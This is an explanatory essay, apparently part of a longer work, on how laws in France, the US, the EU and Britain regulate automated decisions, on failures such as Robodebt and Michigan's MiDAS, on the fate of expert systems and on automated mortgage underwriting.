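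The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had other information, including what the caller had said. In that respect they resembled the conference that assessed the false alarm at Thule more than an officer who sees only a score. The study could not establish whether each decision was right for the child.

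An organisation can also test its own reviewers. Airport security services project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A bank could add to an officer's queue some applications where the program's recommendation is known to be wrong, and withhold the outcome until she had decided. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, so the bank would have to plant only a few cases and tell officers afterwards which ones they were.

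## How did lawmakers and public agencies respond to automated decisions?

Lawmakers began to regulate automated decisions in the 1970s, before companies relied on expert systems. France restricted decisions made without a person involved. The United States let lenders automate freely but required them to explain refusals. Later laws mostly combine or adjust these two approaches. The first depends on a person really reviewing the decision and the second on the stated reason being the real one, both of which are hard to check from outside.

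### France and the "flight from responsibility"

The French press revealed that the government planned to connect its records on each citizen through a single identifying number, in a system called SAFARI. The scandal led to the data protection act of 1978, as Djeffal (2020) describes in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. The government's draft of the act would have stopped courts and public agencies from judging a person's conduct by computer alone. Parliament extended the rule to private firms and made it stricter for courts.

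*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) gives the final text of the French law in English. Courts could not use an automatic profile of someone's personality to judge his conduct, even as one consideration among several. Agencies and firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. France therefore banned even decision support of this kind in court, but only decision automation elsewhere. People could also find out and dispute the data and logic a computer had used against them.

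French legislators had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States. According to Djeffal, they accepted that human decisions could be wrong too, but feared that decisions would lose their "humane character" and that officials would use the computer to escape responsibility. Like Weizenbaum, they cared about who would answer for a decision, so proof that computers made fewer mistakes would not have satisfied them.

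A French law of June 2018 later relaxed the rule by widening its exceptions, but kept a ban for court judgements, according to *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018). In the same month, the Constitutional Council ruled that public agencies must not use algorithms that can change their own rules without the agency's control. The Council also ruled that agencies could not cite commercial secrecy to avoid explaining a decision, according to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022). An agency can therefore automate a decision only if it understands the program well enough to explain it.

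### American lenders have to give reasons

The American rules began as a measure against discrimination. In the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, Congress banned lenders from discriminating by race, religion, age and several other characteristics, and required them to give reasons for refusing credit. The Senate committee behind the bill expected that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their chances, and to be able to correct any wrong information the lender had relied on.

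Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender that refuses an applicant because of her score has to name the main factors that lowered it, and cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. Suppose a lender with a single cut-off of 140 refuses the applicant from the earlier scorecard example, who scored 125. One method that the official commentary allows is to compare her with people who only just passed. If they averaged 28 points for their record of missed payments and 18 for housing, while she got 10 and 15, the missed payment is the main reason.

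The lender must give the actual reason, even if it looks irrelevant, such as the age of the applicant's car, but it doesn't have to explain why that factor counts. The applicant can therefore find out that the missed payment belongs to someone with a similar name, but not whether 10 points was a fair score for it.

Congress also set a standard for scorecards, though a narrow one. A White House summary of the bill, held by the Ford Presidential Library (1976), explains that lenders could consider age if they did not use it in a "biased, unscientific, and arbitrary manner". A scoring system that used age had to be "demonstrably and statistically sound", and it could not count old age against an applicant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022) sets out four tests for such a system:

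1. Its developers compared creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who had applied within a reasonable recent period.
2. They built it to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes.
3. They developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

The fourth test deals with part of the problem Brian Cantwell Smith described, that a model can stop fitting the world. But BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* points out that the definition matters only if the system considers age. The regulation classes any system that fails the tests as "judgmental", even if a computer makes the whole decision. The four tests therefore don't require automated lending in general to be accurate.

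The duty to give reasons applies whatever technology the lender uses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, explained this in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). A lender could not excuse itself by arguing that its model was too complicated to understand. It also could not rely on software that estimates the reasons for a model's decisions unless it could check that the estimates were accurate. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025 (the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the guidance had only interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which still require specific reasons. In 2026 the bureau amended other parts of Regulation B, including its provisions on practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate (the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*).

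### The "data shadow" and Article 15

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a rule like the French one for the whole European Community. It explained, in a passage Bygrave quotes, that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them. The Commission said they would lose that ability if institutions made decisions based only on a person's "data shadow", the image of that person in their records.

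In a revised draft of 1992, the Commission added a concern about the people who used the machines. It warned that the results of expert systems had "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that an official might give them too much weight and so abandon his own responsibility. Skitka and her colleagues published their experiment on automation bias seven years later.

The two concerns call for different remedies. A rule requiring a person to be involved in each decision addresses the first, because the applicant then has someone to talk to. It does little about the second, because an official who always believes the computer's output will make the same decision the computer would have made alone.

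The final version became Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which every member state had to put into its own law. It gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions, if four conditions held:

1. There was a decision about the person.
2. It had legal effects for him or significantly affected him.
3. It rested solely on automated processing.
4. The processing was meant to evaluate something personal, such as his creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work.

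Bygrave compared this right to a house of cards, because it collapsed if any one condition failed. A cash machine that refused a customer because his account was empty did not evaluate anything personal, so Article 15 did not apply. The article did apply if a program refused him credit after analysing his payment history. Bygrave was unsure whether it covered a program that refused someone a pension because of his income and savings.

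Exceptions also allowed a firm to automate a decision about a contract if the decision gave the person what he had asked for, or if the firm protected his interests in some other way, such as letting him put his point of view. The Commission's example in 1992 was a bank that approved loans by computer but had someone make a "flesh and blood" study before refusing one. Bygrave objected that people can be harmed even when they get what they ask for. A program that overlooks part of an applicant's circumstances might offer her a loan on worse terms than she deserves, and she might gladly accept it.

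Countries could implement Article 15 as a ban, as Belgium did, or merely let people object, as Norway did. Bygrave read it to mean that even after a successful objection, the firm only had to review its criteria, not change them. Some lawyers called Article 15 the "Kafka provision", according to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), but it gave people little practical help against faceless bureaucracy. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that hardly anyone applied it.

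### What counts as "solely automated"?

Bygrave argued that a decision should count as "solely" automated whenever no person has a real influence on the outcome. On this reading, a decision is still solely automated if an official signs it without actively assessing the computer's result. A literal reading of "solely" would make the rule useless, because people write every program and so no decision is entirely automatic.

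Suppose a bank gives an officer an hour to approve 300 refusals, or 12 seconds each. If her signature counts as human involvement, the bank avoids the rule on automated decisions. The applicants are then worse off than if the bank had openly automated the decision, because they lose their legal protection without getting a real review. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) cites a warning that people often "rubber stamp" a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else.

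European data protection authorities adopted Bygrave's approach in their 2018 guidelines, which say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber's decisions to remove drivers from its app for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what knowledge or qualifications the reviewers had.

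Without such evidence, an outsider can't easily tell real review from nominal review. If officers overrule a program in one case out of a hundred, the program may be very good, or the officers may not be checking its decisions. Planting known errors among the cases, as airports do with X-ray images, would help show which, but European data protection law does not specifically require it.

### Article 22 and two rulings on credit

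The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in 2018, and its Article 22 replaced Article 15. Unlike Article 15, it also covers decisions that don't evaluate anything personal. The rule doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Djeffal notes that the Commission had earlier ruled out consent as an exception, with good reason, since someone who badly needs a job will agree to almost any form of assessment.

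When a firm relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Djeffal argues that Article 22 also governs how engineers design a system, because a firm has to build in ways for people to exercise these rights. For example, the right to contest a refused application is of little use if the bank's software cannot reopen it.

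In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an argument that would have let SCHUFA, a German credit agency, avoid the rule. SCHUFA calculates scores that lenders use to judge how likely people are to repay. A person who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA disclosed only its general method. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

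The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would have to explain the decision but usually wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would have no duty to explain. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object.

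This ruling matters whenever one organisation advises and another decides. Having a loan officer make the final decision does not protect the agency if the score almost always determines that decision. But the court left national courts to work out how strongly a lender must rely on the score to meet the test. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score probably meets it. It is less clear whether a lender that uses the score as one of several considerations does.

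The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit inadequate. The court held that such customers are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company actually used their data. Providing a complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides what to pass on.

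European law has come closer to the American duty to give reasons. The Austrian customer can learn a little more than an American applicant, because she can find out what would have had to change for a different decision. But she usually has to ask for the explanation, while an American lender must send the applicant its reasons, or at least explain how to get them.

### Recent changes

Britain has moved away from a general prohibition. It kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now generally automate significant decisions, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there is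 no "meaningful human involvement", so adding a nominal reviewer does not exempt it from these rules.

The main effect is that human review happens after the decision instead of before it. This is cheaper, but a wrong refusal stands unless the applicant challenges it.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital laws. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present firms find it hard to show necessity, because a bank that could hire more loan officers doesn't strictly need a computer to decide. The customer could still demand human intervention.

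The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with the reviewer more directly. It will require companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since teaching students about the bias only partly protected them in Skitka's experiment.

California's lawmakers concentrated on employment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated management in October 2025, but in September 2026 the state adopted a law against firing workers based on an AI decision alone. As in Europe, the law's effect will depend largely on what a manager has to do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone.

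### Colorado, Michigan and Australia

Public agencies provide the clearest examples of what happens when review of automated decisions is missing or weak. None of the next three failures required advanced AI, and the computers mostly applied simple rules.

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron, described a system that Colorado introduced in 2004 to decide who qualified for food stamps, medical cover and other benefits. Programmers had to translate thousands of pages of regulations into code, and by 2007 they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One rule denied medical cover to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that did not exist in law. Claimants' complaints, a lawsuit and government audits revealed that the system had made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

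Caseworkers were still entering the facts, but nobody had the job of comparing the code with the law. Citron argued that the programmers had in effect made new policy. An agency normally has to publish changes to its rules and invite comments, and it has to give a person notice and a hearing when it rules against her. Neither protection worked against an incorrect line of code, because nobody announced it as a new rule and claimants could not see it.

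She recommended that agencies test their systems, publish the rules in the code and record the rules behind each decision. She also recommended that officials who hear appeals learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. She advised against automating policies that need discretion, but this would not have helped the cancer patients, whose entitlement depended on fixed rules.

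Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud. From October 2013, it compared what they had reported with their employers' wage records, sometimes by spreading a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks. This made someone who lost her job halfway through a quarter appear to have earned money while claiming benefits. MiDAS sent her questions, often to an online account she no longer used, and could treat a failure to answer as evidence of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment.

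Claimants' appeals, a law clinic and a federal lawsuit in 2015 exposed the problem, and the state later reviewed its decisions.

| Fraud findings, 2013–2015 | Number reviewed | Share that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these percentages imply about 44,000 false findings. Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Reviewers were still wrong almost half the time, so they gave people accused of fraud little protection. In 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

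Australia made the averaging mistake on a larger scale. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which expanded rapidly from 2016, the government divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while receiving benefits, and they could not explain the difference, the government claimed that they owed money.

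Suppose a man earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost his job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year, his earnings were A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. To clear himself, he might need payslips from years earlier. Officials had used averaging before, but they had also checked with employers and examined cases individually. Dropping most of these checks let the department go from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

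The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Many complained publicly from the end of 2016, and members of an appeals tribunal found that averages alone could not prove a debt. An appeal against those findings would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method did not fit the law.

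More reviewers might not have prevented this. The arithmetic was right, so an official who applied the averaging rule would have approved every false debt. Review would have helped only if officials could question the rule or had to obtain evidence of what each person had earned in each fortnight. Article 22 might not have prevented it either, because it lets governments authorise automated decisions through laws that include safeguards.

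### The case for automating public decisions

These failures do not show that agencies should return to paper files and individual judgement, because human officials can also be very inconsistent. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, ask why the law should restrict automated decisions at all if they appear quicker and more accurate than human ones. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum cases by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Differences in the cases are unlikely to explain such a gap, so the result probably depended heavily on which judge an applicant got.

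A program cannot vary in this way. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, point out that an algorithm must recommend the same result whenever the inputs are the same, and that this saves time. Speed matters to someone who cannot pay the rent until a benefit arrives. A program also doesn't refuse a claimant because she was rude or because it is late on a Friday. Once an agency finds a wrong rule, it can correct it for everyone at once, which is easier than retraining hundreds of officials who have each misunderstood the law differently.

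But a bad rule still treats people badly when it is applied equally to everyone. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that developed a program in the 1980s to help sort applications. The program learned from earlier admissions decisions and discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the staff had done. Bellenguez and colleagues also warn that circumstances can change without this appearing in the data, as with the insurance applicant who planned to sail around the world.

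The case for automation is therefore strongest where the law leaves no discretion and the agency has reliable facts. Germany adopted a similar rule in 2017, allowing fully automatic administrative decisions only if a law permits them and the official would have had no discretion. The rule excludes most asylum claims, in which someone has to judge whether the applicant is telling the truth, but it includes many tax assessments. It would not have prevented Colorado's errors, so an agency also has to check that its code matches the law.

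An agency can also treat approvals and refusals differently, as the Commission suggested for loans in 1992. Suppose a program can approve 700 of 1,000 benefit claims and would refuse the other 300. If officials spend six minutes on each proposed refusal, they need 30 hours, compared with 100 hours to review every claim. Most claimants get their money quickly, and an official reviews each case before anyone is refused a benefit. The agency will pay some people who do not qualify. It can look for those mistakes later by checking a sample of approvals, but it needs evidence of each mistake before it demands the money back.

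## Did decision making become industrialised?

Most of the expert systems that companies built in the early and mid-1980s did not last long. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) traced by telephone an important group of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. The true share of survivors may be lower, since catalogues tend to list systems that their owners are proud of, and a telephone survey misses companies that no longer exist.

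Gill attributed the programs' short lives mainly to management rather than to technical or economic problems. Users did not accept a system, its developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted.

In *Expert Systems Usage*, a second study of systems from the same period, Gill (1996) related their long-term use to how they had changed people's work. The results fitted theories of job design, which predict that people are more willing to use a system that gives them more control over a task or makes the task less routine. An employer that used an expert system to turn a skilled job into typing and reading out answers may therefore have given its staff a reason to stop using the system. Other differences between the systems could explain part of this association.

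Counts of published cases look more encouraging. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, nearly all in papers published since 1986. But such a count would still include systems that companies dropped after describing them. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature for systems in actual use and found few reports. A British survey in *The use of expert systems in business transformation* found that organisations used the technology very little, and often in routine roles.

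### Why the industry shrank

The companies that sold expert systems were in trouble before most of their customers gave up on the systems. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988), in *Expert systems—the second wave*, reported that the four start-ups that had led the American industry all lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988. Reliable figures for the market were hard to find. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a newsletter's annual review, relied partly on vendors' reports of their own sales, and its editor admitted the method was "less than scientific".

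A 1985 projection, reprinted by Gaines, put the whole AI market in 1990 at 4,245, presumably in millions of dollars. According to Gill, a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth of that size. In 2000, Gaines traced the suppliers of more than 60 expert system tools. Most no longer existed, and the survivors had generally moved into electronic commerce. Teknowledge, Feigenbaum's old company, still had about 50 employees and annual revenue of $12 million.

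Researchers also moved on from expert systems. Gaines found that the number of books in one university library with "expert systems" in the title grew fastest between 1986 and 1992. *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (2023) estimates that the topic's share of machine learning publications peaked at 17.42 per cent in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 1.53 per cent, partly because the rest of the field grew enormously.

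In 2018 the Computer History Museum in California invited people who had built and sold expert systems to explain what went wrong. The transcript in Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) shows that they agreed on very little. Feigenbaum said the head of Fujitsu's laboratories had told him in 1987 that "it's too hard to get the knowledge." He added that XCON, the program that configured Digital's computers, had cost $2.7 million a year to maintain because the products kept changing.

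Doug Lenat, an AI researcher who had advised one of the vendors, blamed the tools. Customers found the advanced features so complicated that they switched them off, and what remained was not enough to make a system worth its cost. Brad Allen of Inference recalled selling a million dollars' worth of software a month almost as soon as his company had a product. He later realised these buyers were early adopters, many of them spending government money. After trying the software, they decided it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

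Feigenbaum also described a "giant wall" between the research departments that liked expert systems and the computing departments that ran a company's main systems. Computing staff feared they would lose their jobs if anything broke. When he tried to get IntelliCorp's software into everyday use at Shell, the information systems manager thought he was crazy.

Paul Harmon, who had edited the 1990 newsletter, thought there had never been enough demand for large expert systems. He pointed out that vendors of cheap software for personal computers had faded at about the same time as vendors of expensive tools, even though academics did not run the companies selling cheap software. That counts against the popular explanation that the companies failed because professors make poor chief executives. Lenat and others rejected Harmon's view, but they had built these companies, so they had some reason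 to blame the management rather than the idea.

The technical and managerial explanations overlap. Suppose an engineer writes 300 rules for diagnosing faults in a factory's machines and then takes a job elsewhere. The program keeps giving good advice until the factory buys a new machine, when nobody knows which rules to change. Gill might have classed this as a failure to retain a developer. But losing the engineer would have mattered much less if a colleague could have read the rules and changed them safely, which depends on the technology. In *AI memories*, someone who had earned a large bonus for helping one vendor raise money wrote that the company did little to overcome its technical problems.

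Gill's findings therefore show that a program could work well and still not survive, but they do not show that the technology was blameless. The advocates had expected to build the skill into the equipment once and then copy it cheaply, but many systems depended on a few people who had to keep rebuilding it.

### Mortgages by the thousand

Some lenders did automate decisions in large numbers, and one of the first American mortgage systems was an expert system. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) describes this program, which Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, began using in February 1993. The program took information from the application, credit report and property appraisal, and either approved the loan or sent it to an underwriter. Countrywide paid out the approved loans without anyone reviewing the decision. The program was soon handling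 more than 8,500 loans a month, or about 100,000 a year, five times the number of reviews GMAC carried out with ANALYST.

Two much larger organisations, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, followed in 1995. The American government had set them up to support home ownership. They buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to the public, and lenders can use the money to make new loans. Before approving an application, a lender wants to know whether one of them will buy the mortgage. Underwriters used to work this out by comparing each file with a long set of guidelines and using judgement where the guidelines allowed. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter gave lenders an answer by computer.

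The lender entered the applicant's income, debts and savings and details of the loan and property into an underwriting program, which added her credit record. A statistical model then estimated the risk from the outcomes of earlier mortgages, while separate rules checked whether the company buying the mortgage accepted loans of that type and size. One such program, Loan Prospector, originally sorted applications into three groups.

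| Result | What it meant | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Freddie Mac would buy the loan if the information was true and the property acceptable | Checked documents and completed the loan |
| Refer | The program could not accept the file as it stood | An underwriter reviewed the application |
| Caution | The file showed serious risks | An underwriter could still look for strong reasons to lend |

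The program could thus approve an application without an underwriter's judgement, but a person was supposed to consider the application before it was refused. The European Commission had described the same arrangement in its 1992 example of a bank. This arrangement protects applicants only if the lender pays an underwriter to do the review, and a lender with plenty of customers may avoid that cost by treating "refer" as a refusal.

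Freddie Mac's program determined only which mortgages Freddie Mac would buy, and the lender still decided whether to lend. But a lender that relied on selling its mortgages had little reason to refuse an application marked "accept" and a strong reason to avoid one marked "caution". The applicant might never have heard of the organisation whose program largely determined the outcome, much like the German borrowers whom SCHUFA scored.

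### Did the programs choose better loans?

The best-known comparison of automated and manual underwriting is *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002) by Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Gail Perry and Peter Zorn. It used about a thousand loans that Freddie Mac had bought in the early 1990s under a programme for borrowers with lower incomes. Underwriters who reviewed these loans judged roughly half of them acceptable. The Loan Prospector software, assessing the same files, accepted nearly nine in ten, yet the loans it accepted defaulted less often than those the underwriters had accepted.

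Ranking loan applicants more accurately by risk can increase approvals and reduce the default rate together. As an invented example, suppose 40 of 1,000 applicants would default. Underwriters who accept 520 of them and are no better than chance at spotting bad loans will accept about 21, a default rate of 4 per cent. A program that accepts 870 but concentrates its refusals on the riskiest applications might accept only 24 bad loans, or 2.8 per cent. The total number of defaults can still rise, because there are more loans.

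Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which owned the program and wanted lenders to use it. Like the tests of X-MATE, the comparison covered only loans that a lender had already approved, so it left out the applicants lenders had rejected.

An experiment on car loans avoids much of this problem. In *Rise of the Machines*, Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams studied a lender that assigned about 140,000 applications at random to an algorithm or to human underwriters. Loans approved by the algorithm earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate than those approved by the underwriters. The lender still could not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. But random assignment made the two groups of applicants alike, so the difference in results came from how the algorithm and the underwriters chose among them and set terms. The experiment extends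 Dawes's findings on simple formulas from the laboratory to a working business, at least for a decision whose outcome is easy to record.

Outside economists Christopher Foote, Lara Loewenstein and Paul Willen, who worked for Federal Reserve banks, also studied how the mortgage programs affected lending as a whole. In *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, they concluded that computers shortened processing times in the 1990s and largely replaced human assessments of credit risk. The new models also changed who could borrow. Underwriters had been wary of applicants whose debt payments would take up a large share of their income, but this share added little to the models' predictions of default. So the programs accepted higher levels of debt than the old guidelines usually had.

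Expert systems were meant to copy the specialist's skill, but the mortgage programs succeeded by replacing it with a different method, as Langlois observed machines usually do. They could do this because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had years of repayment records, whereas the life insurance underwriter in Clifford and colleagues' study never learned what happened to his cases.

Repayment records can also mislead when lenders change their behaviour. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig examined American subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit. They fitted a statistical model to loans from years when lenders sold fewer of their mortgages to investors. The model underestimated defaults in later years, when lenders sold more. A lender that plans to sell a loan has little reason to check facts that the buyer's model leaves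 out, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. A borrower in 2006 could therefore present a different risk from a borrower in 1998 with the same recorded facts.

These were not mainly the loans that Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter handled, so the study does not test those programs. But it shows how a model can fail because people have adapted to it. In Smith's example from Thule, the radar's model left out the moon, whereas in lending, using a model can change the conditions it was built to describe.

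### Rules under other names

Programs with hand-written rules outlasted the expert systems industry. Many of the surviving vendors began to sell "business rules" software, which lets a company keep its policies separate from the rest of its programs. For example, a bank can raise the minimum income for a credit card without asking programmers to search through its account system. The MYCIN team had aimed for the same separation.

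At the 2018 meeting, Harmon explained that business rules were much easier to collect than an expert's knowledge, because almost all of them came from procedures already written in a rulebook. He had heard that the bank Wells Fargo had 300 people working on them. Companies found a large use for the inference engine once they stopped trying to reproduce judgement with it. In Simon's terms, they were automating programmed decisions that clerks had made. But a rulebook is not always easy to translate, as Colorado's benefits system showed.

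Larger software companies absorbed the technology too. Feigenbaum recalled that some Oracle employees attended a day-long course on expert systems in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon they had decided that they could build the technology into their own database software and did not need the specialists. Gaines called this pattern the Michie effect, after the British AI pioneer Donald Michie, who had noticed that people stop regarding a technique as intelligent once they understand how it works. Use of the term "expert system" therefore declined more than the use of rules did.

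In 2005 Thomas Davenport and Jeanne Harris argued in *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that automated decisions had finally arrived. They agreed with the builders that specialist knowledge had been difficult to extract and maintain. They added that the decision support tools managers had used instead were usually separate from the software that ran the business, so a manager had to work out an answer in one program and carry it out in another. The newer systems did both. An airline's software, for example, could work out a fare from the number of empty seats and the time of purchase, then offer it to the customer.

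One of Davenport and Harris's examples was DeepGreen Financial, an online lender that needed only eight employees to process about 400 loan applications a day, partly because it concentrated on customers with the best credit, whose applications were easy to judge. A high rate of automation can therefore depend as much on which customers a company chooses as on how capable its software is. Davenport and Harris thought the technology suited frequent, rapid decisions with well-understood criteria and information already in electronic form. Hayes-Roth had also recommended narrow problems on which experts agreed, but he still expected to begin with an expert.

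### The factory comparison returns

Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School revived the comparison with factories in *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020). They used the term "AI factory" for the part of a company that turns data into predictions and choices on a large scale. Its four components are a data pipeline that collects and cleans information, algorithms that use it to make predictions, an experimentation platform that tests whether changes have the intended effect, and software infrastructure that connects these to the rest of the business. Employees design and supervise the process but do not handle each case.

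Modern systems differ from the factory of the 1980s mainly in where their skill comes from. At a later session of the Computer History Museum meeting, Feigenbaum said his group had wanted "a gold bar" from a doctor, meaning her rules and good judgement in one package. For a program about lung disease, they got about 400 rules by studying roughly 215 cases that a doctor had explained. Modern systems, he said, instead use "gold dust", perhaps 100,000 examples that each carry only a label, such as a photograph of a skin growth marked as cancer. Reid Smith, who had worked on AI at the oil services company Schlumberger, said he had never seen enough labelled examples in his own projects for this approach.

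Iansiti and Lakhani's leading example was Ant Financial, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay. It served more than ten times as many customers as the largest American banks, with less than a tenth of the employees. That is over a hundred times as many customers per employee, but it overstates Ant's advantage, because many of its customers only made payments, which take far less work than a mortgage. MYbank, an online lender that Ant helped found, is a closer comparison. It advertised small business loans that took three minutes to apply for and one second to approve, with no human involvement.

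The experimentation platform is the most useful addition to the older idea, because it gives the factory a form of quality control. A lender can apply a new cut-off to a random tenth of its applicants and compare the results with the rest. It can also lend to a few people just below the cut-off to see whether it has been refusing good customers, which neither GMAC nor American Express is known to have tried. But experiments measure only the outcomes a company chooses to record. An online shop can learn within hours whether a higher price increased that day's profit, but it may never learn that some customers did not return because of the price.

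Many of the decisions in an AI factory also did not exist before it. Millions of times a day, an online platform chooses which advertisement to show a visitor, and each mistake costs very little. No clerk ever made that choice for each person who opened a newspaper. These decisions fit the factory comparison better than any the advocates discussed in the 1980s. They greatly increase the number of automated decisions, but they are not evidence that machines have taken over the decisions that managers and professionals used to make.

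### Companies in 2026

Recent surveys show that AI is spreading through business, but they do not show that most companies have become AI factories. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they were using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*, discussed these figures in August 2026. Most American firms are small, so the share of firms using AI is a poor guide to the share of workers or customers affected.

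Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, reported that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Agents are AI systems that can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. About 37 per cent of firms reported any effect on operating profit, roughly the same as a year earlier. The survey relies on what companies say about themselves. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and has no obvious commercial reason to understate the effect on profit, so the profit figure is somewhat more persuasive than the reported growth in agents.

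Profit has not followed, perhaps because companies need years to redesign their work around new technology, or because competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. Some may have spent as much on checking and correcting the output as they saved. The survey results do not distinguish between these explanations, and they would look the same if firms were using agents mainly for tasks that had never cost much.

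Neither survey measures how far decision making has been industrialised. A company that uses a language model to tidy up its emails counts as an AI user, as does an insurer whose software settles claims without a person. A bank that has refused loans by scorecard since the 1980s may answer that it does not use AI, because of the Michie effect. Even "scaling agents" could mean that an agent issues refunds by itself or that it drafts replies which an employee must approve.

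A survey would have to cover one type of decision at a time to find out who makes the decisions. For small business loans, it could measure how many applications the software decided alone, how many it referred to a loan officer, how long officers spent on each referral, and how often they disagreed with the software.
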